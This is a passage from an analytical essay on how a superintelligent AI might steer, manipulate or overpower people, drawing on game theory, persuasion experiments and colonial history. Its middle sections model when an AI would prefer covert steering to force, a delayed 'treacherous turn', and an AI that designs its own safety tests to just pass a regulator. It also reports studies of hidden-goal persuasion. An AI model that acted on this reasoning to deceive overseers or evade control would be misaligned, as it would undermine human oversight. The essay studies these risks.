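Rulers who kill less also tend to be safer after leaving office. Those with no recorded political killings had a 36% chance of exile, prison or death within a year of leaving, compared with 86% for those whose governments killed more than 10,000 people a year. Guriev and Treisman don't claim that the killings caused the difference, and a ruler with fierce enemies might both kill more and be more likely to face exile, prison or death. The less violent rulers also keep police and armies in reserve, so the figures don't show that influence works without any force behind it.

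Such governments are vulnerable to the informed elite, who can see how badly a ruler is doing. Writing for the Cato Institute, the same authors add that in highly modern countries this group is generally too large for manipulation to work. For an AI, the equivalent would be the engineers who monitor it and, probably more important, rival AIs that can recognise its methods.

### The chance of discovery

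Suppose an AI gets 8 units of value a month by steering people, who still keep some resources for themselves. Ruling by force would bring it 10 a month, but an attempt has only a 60% chance of success and does 100 units of damage either way. If the attempt fails, people shut the AI down for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month:

value of force = 0.6 × 10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) − 100 = 500

Let d be the chance each month that people discover the steering. If they then shut the AI down, steering is worth:

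8 ÷ (1 − 0.99(1 − d))

If the AI can still fight after discovery, but with only a 40% chance of beating people who are now on their guard, fighting is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 at that point. Steering is then worth:

(8 + 0.99 × d × 300) ÷ (1 − 0.99(1 − d))

| Chance of discovery per month | Value of steering if discovery means shutdown | Value of steering if the AI can still fight |
|---|---|---|
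| 0.1% | 728 | 755 |
| 0.5% | 535 | 634 |
| 1% | 402 | 551 |
| 2% | 268 | 468 |

Force is worth 500, so an AI that can't survive being discovered should steer if the monthly risk of discovery is below about 0.6%. At that level, people have a slightly better than even chance of discovering the steering within ten years. An AI that could still fight after discovery would accept a monthly risk of up to 1.5%.

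The risk of exposure grows with the number of people the AI has to keep persuaded. If each person has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance per month of working out what is happening and convincing everyone else, the total risk with 60 people is about 0.6% a month. It is therefore safer for the AI to steer a few powerful people than a whole electorate, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that persuasion will give an AI the most influence where power is already concentrated.

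Steering also takes time. If it produced nothing for the first two years, its value at a 0.5% monthly risk would fall from 535 to about 373, and the AI would do better to fight.

### Steering that ends in takeover

The comparison changes if the AI expects to grow stronger. Suppose that in three years it would have a 98% chance of winning and would lose only 20 units by fighting, making force worth 960 units. At a 0.5% monthly risk of discovery and shutdown, steering for three years and then attacking is worth about 782 today, while steering permanently is worth 535. During those three years, nobody could tell from the AI's behaviour which plan it had chosen.

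Bostrom calls this change of conduct the treacherous turn, and his pi-calculating machine makes it too. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines that for years, smarter driverless trucks and military drones turn out to be safer. Engineers conclude that intelligence makes AI safe, and a very capable new system then passes all their tests because it is biding its time.

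The AI needn't manipulate anyone beforehand. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* points out that an AI that can't yet take what it wants may prefer honest trade. The AI also doesn't need a plan from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A test for hidden intentions would find nothing before the AI had that idea.

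If an AI planning to turn on humans behaved perfectly in every test, people could learn nothing from its good behaviour. But a real one might make mistakes. Suppose such an AI revealed its intentions in 1% of tests. Someone who first thought an AI equally likely to be treacherous or safe would, after 300 clean tests, put the chance of treachery at about 5%. This reasoning fails if the AI can recognise tests and takes extra care in them.

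Steering can also last. Once an AI is almost certain to win, discovery hardly matters, because it can fall back on force. Its choice then depends on whether willing people are worth more to it than conquered ones. In the example, force brings 10 a month and steering 8, so the AI attacks. If it couldn't replace willing workers, ruling by force might bring only 7 a month, and even with a 98% chance of success an attack would be worth no more than 666. Steering people indefinitely would be worth more, so the AI would have no reason to attack until machines could do the work. How long manipulation would last therefore depends on whether an AI would go on needing people, which Thompson and Mohseni disagree about.

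### Persuasion without lying

An AI could steer people without telling them anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much this can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows the persuader's goal.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report every result honestly.

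With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 guilty people in every 100. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and some of the innocent. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook treatment, includes a version in which the chance of guilt after an incriminating result is 3/4. The judge still convicts, so the prosecutor can afford to incriminate more innocent people. Let z be the share of them that the investigation incriminates. By Bayes' rule:

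chance of guilt after an incriminating result = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7z)

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 1/2. That means 0.7z can be as high as 0.3, so the prosecutor sets z at 3/7:

share of defendants convicted = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor can't push the figure higher, because at least half the people the judge convicts have to be guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader who is free to lie can't do better than this against a rational listener.

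The evidence leaves the judge no worse off. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With it, she correctly convicts 30 of every 100 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70% of the time. A rational listener can always ignore what she hears, so evidence can't make her decisions worse on average by her own standards. But it can leave other people worse off, including the 30 innocent defendants in every 100 who go to prison.

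An AI that designed its own safety tests could treat a regulator the same way. If the regulator approved any system she considered at least 50% likely to be safe, the AI would want tests that made her just confident enough to approve it.

The judge could protect herself by convicting only when guilt was at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate one in 21 innocent defendants instead of three in seven. She would convict a third of all defendants and reach the right verdict in 97% of cases. But she would have to keep to this rule even when weaker evidence made conviction seem like the better choice.

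Rival persuaders can protect the person they are trying to persuade. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose what evidence to look for, competition can, under certain conditions, force them to reveal everything. AIs with opposed goals might similarly expose one another's selective evidence. But they would have no reason to do so on a subject where they all wanted the same thing, such as weaker human control over AI.

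### Listeners who make mistakes

The guarantee fails if the listener misjudges the evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation never incriminates an innocent person. The prosecutor can then incriminate everybody, and the judge will convict all 100 defendants and be right 30% of the time, which is worse than she would have done with no evidence.

*Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) examines a judge who learns how reliable the prosecutor is from a limited sample of past cases. More cases don't always help her, and the prosecutor gives her the most information at an intermediate sample size. A judge with very few cases is easy to fool. One with a huge number is close to perfectly rational, and the prosecutor can persuade a perfectly rational judge with evidence that is only just strong enough. Between these extremes, he presumably has to provide stronger evidence in case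 she underestimates his reliability.

An AI would therefore gain more from human error than from selectively presenting true evidence, which can influence people only up to a fixed limit. How much more depends on how often people make such errors, which experiments on AI persuasion can partly measure.

### Where manipulation begins

Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to change what someone does: altering their incentives with payments or threats, making an action easier, and giving them information. An AI could use any of these fairly or unfairly. If it openly pays a town to host a data centre, that is trade. If it has first secretly driven the town's main employer out of business, residents may gladly accept the same payment, but would reject it if they knew the AI had caused their need for money. Blackmail is closer to domination than to manipulation because the victim understands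 what is happening.

The prosecutor is a harder case. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing and convicts anyway, so he hasn't deceived her. But she would reject his choice of investigation if she could insist on a better one. Whether he has manipulated her depends on whether manipulation requires deception or whether exploiting control over what others can find out is enough. The second view seems more useful for AI, because an AI that decided what a government could learn might control many of the government's decisions without making a false statement.

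Good advice can also become a means of control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only talk. The variable ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice, and it changes after every message:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, someone who begins by ignoring the AI ends up following it about two-thirds of the time. Oberman proves that an AI rewarded for the person's approval in each round should cultivate reliance if it is patient enough. In one example, the best strategy cultivates reliance in conversations of 16 rounds but never in conversations of 15. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't undo what the AI has already changed.

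### Whether contented people have lost anything

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't find the way by himself. He still wants the same things as before and may be happy with the arrangement.

In the model he has lost power, because Oberman measures power by what people could still secure no matter what the AI said. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, according to which a servant with a kind master is still unfree because the master decides whether to be kind. Someone who thinks only well-being matters would reply that nothing has gone wrong as long as people live well.

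That reply is hard to apply to an AI that can influence how satisfied people feel, since it may have arranged their contentment. It also leaves them with no protection if the AI later stops needing them. But dependence isn't always a loss. Patients usually benefit from depending on surgeons whose work they can't judge, though they can also get a second opinion or leave. People under an AI's influence would lose something important if they could no longer do either.

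*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could have reason to manage people's power to overrule it, because that power has little weight in such a goal. People would formally keep their authority, but it would have no practical effect.

### Losing influence without anyone planning it

People might also lose control without any AI deciding to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse an outrageous order. If AI did all this work better, votes, strikes and boycotts would have much less power. States funded by oil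 revenue instead of taxes already tend to depend less on their citizens and are less accountable to them.

As in Sotala's gradual takeover, each handover of control to AI would make sense to whoever made it, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind faster rivals. A remedy in one area of society could cause trouble in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

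Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while they decide less and less. In the more extreme result, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, as Smith feared, until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which people working alone lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants whose output no longer reflects human values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining it.

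*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed objections. Its main point is that people own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property either, since an owner can let AIs run a company without supervision and still collect the profits. The more likely outcome is then that a small group of people becomes very powerful. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI leaving all humans powerless.

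This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it gives little reassurance to the many people who own almost no capital. It also faces Mohseni's objection that somebody has to enforce property law. If the few humans still in charge had AIs that told them the truth, they could see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. But if their AIs were even slightly unreliable, these people might approve one sensible-looking change after another without learning how much control they had given up.

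*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could greatly improve on human judgement, and that a slow problem gives people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related sociological criticism that in gradual scenarios each change reinforces the next and nothing pushes back. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course, so he expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

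He is probably right that people would resist, but whether they succeeded would depend on when they began. A general strike is a serious threat to a government that needs workers, but much less so once AI runs its factories and police. People would therefore have the best chance of stopping the process early, when they might still be growing richer and have few obvious reasons to try.

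## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

People can resist an AI's influence early only if they notice it, and they have reason to worry only if it is strong. Experiments can partly measure whether people notice the influence and how strong it is. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive AI, a human persuader or a chatbot that discusses something neutral, then compare their views. The results so far are strong for AI that argues openly and mixed for AI that hides what it is doing.

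### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them also chose the topics. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

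| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
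| AI | None | About 13 |

The shifts are relative to a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were more persuasive than every human group, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

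In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers were writing to strangers, so the result doesn't show that an AI would outperform them when they work face to face. Giving away part of £1 is also easy to agree to.

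### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The experiments used different models, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears within weeks and a little lasts for months.

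An AI that wanted to keep people persuaded would therefore have to keep talking to them. Suppose each conversation moves someone 13 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects simply add up. With one conversation a month, the total shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next:

13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22

22 × 0.4 ≈ 9

One question Hackenburg and colleagues list for future research is whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations accumulate. People might also get tired of an assistant that kept returning to the same subject.

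### Persuasion that people don't notice

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more covert form of persuasion. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

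This suggests that an AI would have difficulty steering the public without being noticed. Open argument had more than ten times the effect, but it also reveals the AI's aim. The covert effect may be small because the policy seldom came up. If so, an AI that raised it more often would have more influence but also a greater chance of being discovered. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

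A shift of one percentage point could still decide a close vote. If an AI moved one voter in 100 from no to yes, support would rise from 49.5% to 50.5%, but the AI would have to reach nearly the whole electorate.

Ordinary conversation seems to have little influence by itself. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side changed people's views, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. But giving a model a hidden goal can make a difference. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. Gemini 3 Pro used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate people. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone,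 it used these tactics in 8.8% of its replies and still changed some people's beliefs. How often it used them did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

The most worrying result for human oversight comes from an experiment with experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that method, but the experts didn't know it had been picked at random. They followed the agent 86% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

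The agent's preferences also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. The agent's direct advice on what to recommend had a smaller effect, which the trial was too small to distinguish from chance. An AI might therefore influence a conclusion more by shaping the steps that lead to it than by giving direct advice.

This result is compatible with the weak effect of the covert chatbot. The experts had asked for help with a technical choice and had little reason to prefer one method, whereas the chatbot's users already had a view and hadn't asked anyone to change it. The trial suggests that an AI could gain more from advising a few officials than from lobbying millions of voters, especially when the officials have no firm opinion. It doesn't show that experts would accept an agent's recommendation if they could see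 it was bad.

### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can produce. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

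Across the groups, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling added about the same amount:

4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

If that trend continued, moving people another ten points would take more than 500 claims in 14 minutes, or one every second and a half, which is faster than anyone could read them. A superintelligence therefore couldn't become vastly more persuasive just by saying more, though it might choose much better claims or do something other than argue.

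Facts matter in other experiments too. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories lost most of its effect when it couldn't use evidence or reasoned argument. Making the AI concise halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, without detectably weakening the effect. By the trend above, cutting that many claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, which is too little for the experiment to have detected. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports on research in which a bot presented the same facts in several styles, including one that used questions to help people persuade themselves. People's views shifted by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whichever style the bot used.

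The evidence conflicts on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports a 2025 experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 outperformed human opponents in 64% of debates and was more persuasive when it tailored its arguments to the individual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that personalisation made little difference in that experiment. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion mattered more than size. The larger experiment deserves more weight, although neither tested an AI that had interacted with the same person for years.

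An AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* reports that when researchers told GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the humans. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. These participants clearly didn't know how far to trust the evidence, as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model always does.

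*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI substantially changed average belief in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the model to say only accurate things greatly reduced its ability to mislead, but this protects people only from an AI that follows the instruction. A later correction also reversed the effect, which would help even against a dishonest AI if people had another source they trusted.

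### Whether warnings protect people

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument does very little to change how much it persuades them. Dir.bg's *Изкуственият интелект лесно може да промени и оформи политическите ви възгледи* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. Some arguments were labelled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. On average, the arguments shifted people's views by nearly 10 points out of 100. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the label made almost no difference to the size of the shift.

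Telling people what the AI is trying to do looks more promising. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was promoting a policy. Some saw only a notice that it was an AI, and others saw a card disclosing that it meant to persuade them. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little teaching about AI gives some protection.

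A similar warning had no detectable effect in *Just the Facts*. Belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points among people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them. But the estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise, and the warning could have made the drop as much as six points smaller. The subject may also matter, since someone who has doubts about a conspiracy theory might welcome a good argument against it.

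All these warnings came from researchers who knew the AI's goal. If a superintelligence hid its goal, somebody would have to discover it before they could warn anyone.

### Reaching people outside experiments

Experimenters pay people to listen, but campaigns have to find listeners. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. That is about 1.2% of the texts. If each text went to a different person and each conversation had the full 13-point effect, the average shift among everyone who received one would be:

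0.012 × 13 ≈ 0.15 points

AI persuasion is also more expensive than it looks, because finding listeners costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included this cost when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Simon gives its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods. An AI that people already consulted every day would avoid most of the cost of finding listeners.

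Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large real-world effects and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it for Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI reported had almost no genuine audience. These findings make it reasonable to doubt that AI is already swaying elections. They are weaker evidence against hidden steering, because advertisements aren't conversations and a successful covert operation might never be reported.

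Voters have more reason to listen during a real election campaign, but tend to hold firmer views. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a conversation with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points. About one in 25 respondents in the United States and about one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, but nobody checked how they eventually voted.

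### Evidence for or against large-scale steering

Nearly all these experiments test current models, on a single issue, with people who can end the conversation at any time. The argument for steering concerns a system that might also choose what news people see, pay their wages and be their closest confidant. Such a system could change what people do without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the contest with the debaters, found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions. These had little relation to the effects on attitudes, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss influence on behaviour.

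Researchers have tested control over information only indirectly. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes language models that changed the slant of people's posts while improving them, even when told to keep the meaning. In simulations based on data from X and Facebook, these small changes built up and shifted opinion across the network. However, simulated users don't argue back or leave the site, so the result shows only how such steering could work.

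A trial that could reliably detect small effects would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, researchers need about this many people in each group:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² = 40,000

Outside researchers would need fewer participants if they also measured people's views beforehand. Even so, an AI company could see effects in its own records that outside researchers had no practical way to detect.

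The case that AI could steer people on a large scale would be much stronger if an assistant covertly changed users' votes or spending over a year, with a larger effect the more they used it. It would also be stronger if experts followed an agent's hidden preference even when the better option was clear, or when they were deciding how closely to supervise the agent. If newer models persuaded people more than older ones did with the same number of claims, that would suggest a superintelligence could go well beyond today's results.

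The case would be weaker if covert effects stayed near one percentage point even when the subject came up every day, or if experts stopped following their AI agent once a second agent argued for the other option. The second possibility would be fairly easy to test, and the result would matter a good deal, because a government that suspected its AI adviser of steering it could most easily respond by consulting another AI.

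## Historical and biological cases of unequal power

Unlike participants in a persuasion experiment, who can stop whenever they like, many human groups and other species have lived beside a stronger party they could neither escape nor defeat. Their histories can't settle what an AI would do, but they help identify the conditions under which strong parties traded, took what they wanted or stayed away.

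### Treaties and battles in North America

White settlers in the United States wanted land that Native Americans already held, and could try to get it by treaty or by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) argued that the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the model in one line, which applies to each side:

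surplus from trade = cost of fighting − gain from fighting − cost of trading

Suppose a war would cost settlers 50 and win them land worth 30 more than they could get by negotiating, while negotiating would cost them 10. Their surplus from trade is 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, so they negotiate. If the federal army covers 40 of the war's cost, the surplus falls to 10 − 30 − 10 = −30, and the settlers prefer war. The war is as destructive as before, and taxpayers lose 40 while the settlers gain only 30 compared with negotiating.

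Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's data on treaties and battles with Native Americans. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army expanded during the Civil War, battles soared and treaties ceased. Settlers once had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. The standing army shifted that burden to others and created officers whose careers depended on fighting. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, General William Sherman complained in 1866 that he couldn't see how to find a decent excuse for an Indian war.

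Other things changed at the same time. Farming peoples in the East had clear land rights that neighbouring tribes recognised, which made negotiation easier. Peoples on the Plains who followed the bison found it harder to enforce land rights. The white population was also growing quickly, and railways were crossing the continent. Congress ended treaty-making by law in 1871, so the end of the series is a poor guide to how willing anyone was to bargain. The figures fit the claim that an army paid for by others made war more likely, but they can't separate the army's effect from that of the other changes.

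Treaties weren't necessarily fair exchanges, either. Truth on the Market's short summary of *Raid or Trade?* notes that tribes at first often seemed inclined to drop their claims when settlers moved in. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the government had paid about $800 million for Native American land by the twentieth century. But it also describes an 1851 sale in which the Santee Sioux gave up 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre, and the government then failed to pay what it owed. The minimum price of federal land was then $1.25 an acre, about 21 times as much.

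Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that the choice between raiding and trading leaves out the coercion that came before many deals. In their model, settlers first decide how much violence or disruption to inflict, and Native people decide how strongly to resist. Only then do the settlers make an offer, and a refusal leads to war. Without the model's other terms, the condition for accepting is roughly:

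lowest acceptable price = (chance of keeping the land by fighting × its value to them) ÷ value to them of each unit paid

Suppose an Indigenous people negotiating a land treaty would have a 50% chance of keeping their land if they fought. The land is worth 100 to them, and they have little use for settlers' goods, so each unit of payment is worth only 0.5. Fighting is then worth 50 to them, and they will accept no less than 100 units of payment. If settlers drive off the game, the land might be worth only 60, and each unit of payment might be worth 1 because the people now have to buy food. The lowest price they will accept falls to 30 units without any fighting. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a thesis on the terms of such treaties, concludes that the government used its military strength to reduce what it paid.

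An AI could use the same method by making people dependent on its services before offering to buy their land or power stations. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price. Other AIs might give people facing an AI this kind of support.

### A century of trade in Acadia

In 1605, French colonists began settling Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. Candela and Geloso describe more than a century of peace between the colonists and the Mi'kmaq, the Native people of the area, while wars broke out in Quebec and New England. By the 1750s there were about 16,000 well-armed Acadians and at most about 2,500 Mi'kmaq.

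Candela and Geloso attribute the peace largely to the weakness of the state. Anyone in Acadia who wanted a war had to fight it themselves, and both peoples made decisions in assemblies that required broad agreement. In Quebec, by contrast, settlers could call on France. In 1665 the French crown sent about 1,200 soldiers to defend a colony of 3,215 people, and taxpayers elsewhere largely paid for them.

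The two peoples also had a lot to gain from each other. The Mi'kmaq supplied furs and game, the Acadians supplied cloth, tools and farm produce, and the two groups intermarried. But trade alone can't explain the peace, because violence was frequent in other regions with much larger fur trades.

The Acadians' choice of land may have mattered as much as the weak state. They built dykes to drain the coastal marshes and left the wooded uplands to Mi'kmaq hunters, so they gained good farmland without taking any from their neighbours. This arrangement might not have lasted, because the Acadian population grew by about 4.7% a year between 1710 and 1755, doubling every 15 years. At that rate it would have reached 128,000 by 1800, and farmers who had run out of marsh might have turned to the uplands.

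The arrangement between the Mi'kmaq and the Acadians ended in 1755, when British forces deported at least 7,000 Acadians, mainly at the urging of New England settlers who wanted the land. London had disapproved of the plan but later paid for it. The settlers who followed had the backing of a government and an army, and the authorities often sided with them when they ignored Mi'kmaq land claims. Good relations with one strong neighbour did not protect the Mi'kmaq from the next, and good relations with one AI might not protect people from another.

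### How disease shaped colonial rule

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) studies 64 former colonies, mainly to explain why some are richer than others today, but its data also bear on how strong parties use their power. Europeans settled some colonies in large numbers and demanded courts and elected assemblies like those at home. In colonies where few Europeans settled, the colonial powers set up extractive states, whose main purpose was to transfer wealth to the coloniser.

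Disease helped determine what kind of colony a place became. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72% of its European settlers died. A British committee decided against sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River because it thought too many would die, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

| Estimated deaths per 1,000 Europeans per year | Number of colonies | Average share of population of European descent in 1900 |
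|---|---|---|
| Below 65.4 | 14 | 32% |
| 65.4 to 78.1 | 18 | 26% |
| 78.1 to 280 | 17 | 8% |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% |

Europeans ruled colonies where their own death rates were high as well as those where they were low, but high death rates made local people hard to replace. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops. Rulers who couldn't bring in their own farmers and labourers had to use the people already there, and often did so brutally. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates that taxes in the Belgian Congo took nearly 60% of Africans' income in the 1920s and 1930s. In healthier colonies, such as Australia and the United States, settlers could do the work themselves, so they wanted the land more than local labour.

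A large enough reward could also outweigh the risk of disease. Many Europeans moved to the Caribbean, for example, because incomes there were very high.

The economist David Albouy (2008) criticised the data in a paper also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He found that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates taken from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. He also objected to combining figures for labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of them on campaign. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between death rates and the security of property was no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied under the same title that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample and coded the campaigns inconsistently. In an earlier version of the reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, they accepted his concern about a few extremely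 high death rates but reported that limiting the influence of those rates strengthened the result.

*Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relays a colleague's report that many economists still doubt the data. The dispute is mostly about whether colonial institutions explain modern incomes, which matters little here. But errors in the death rates could also put colonies in the wrong rows of the table, so the table supports a rough pattern at best. Decisions like the one about the convicts are better evidence that disease kept settlers away.

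### North Sentinel Island

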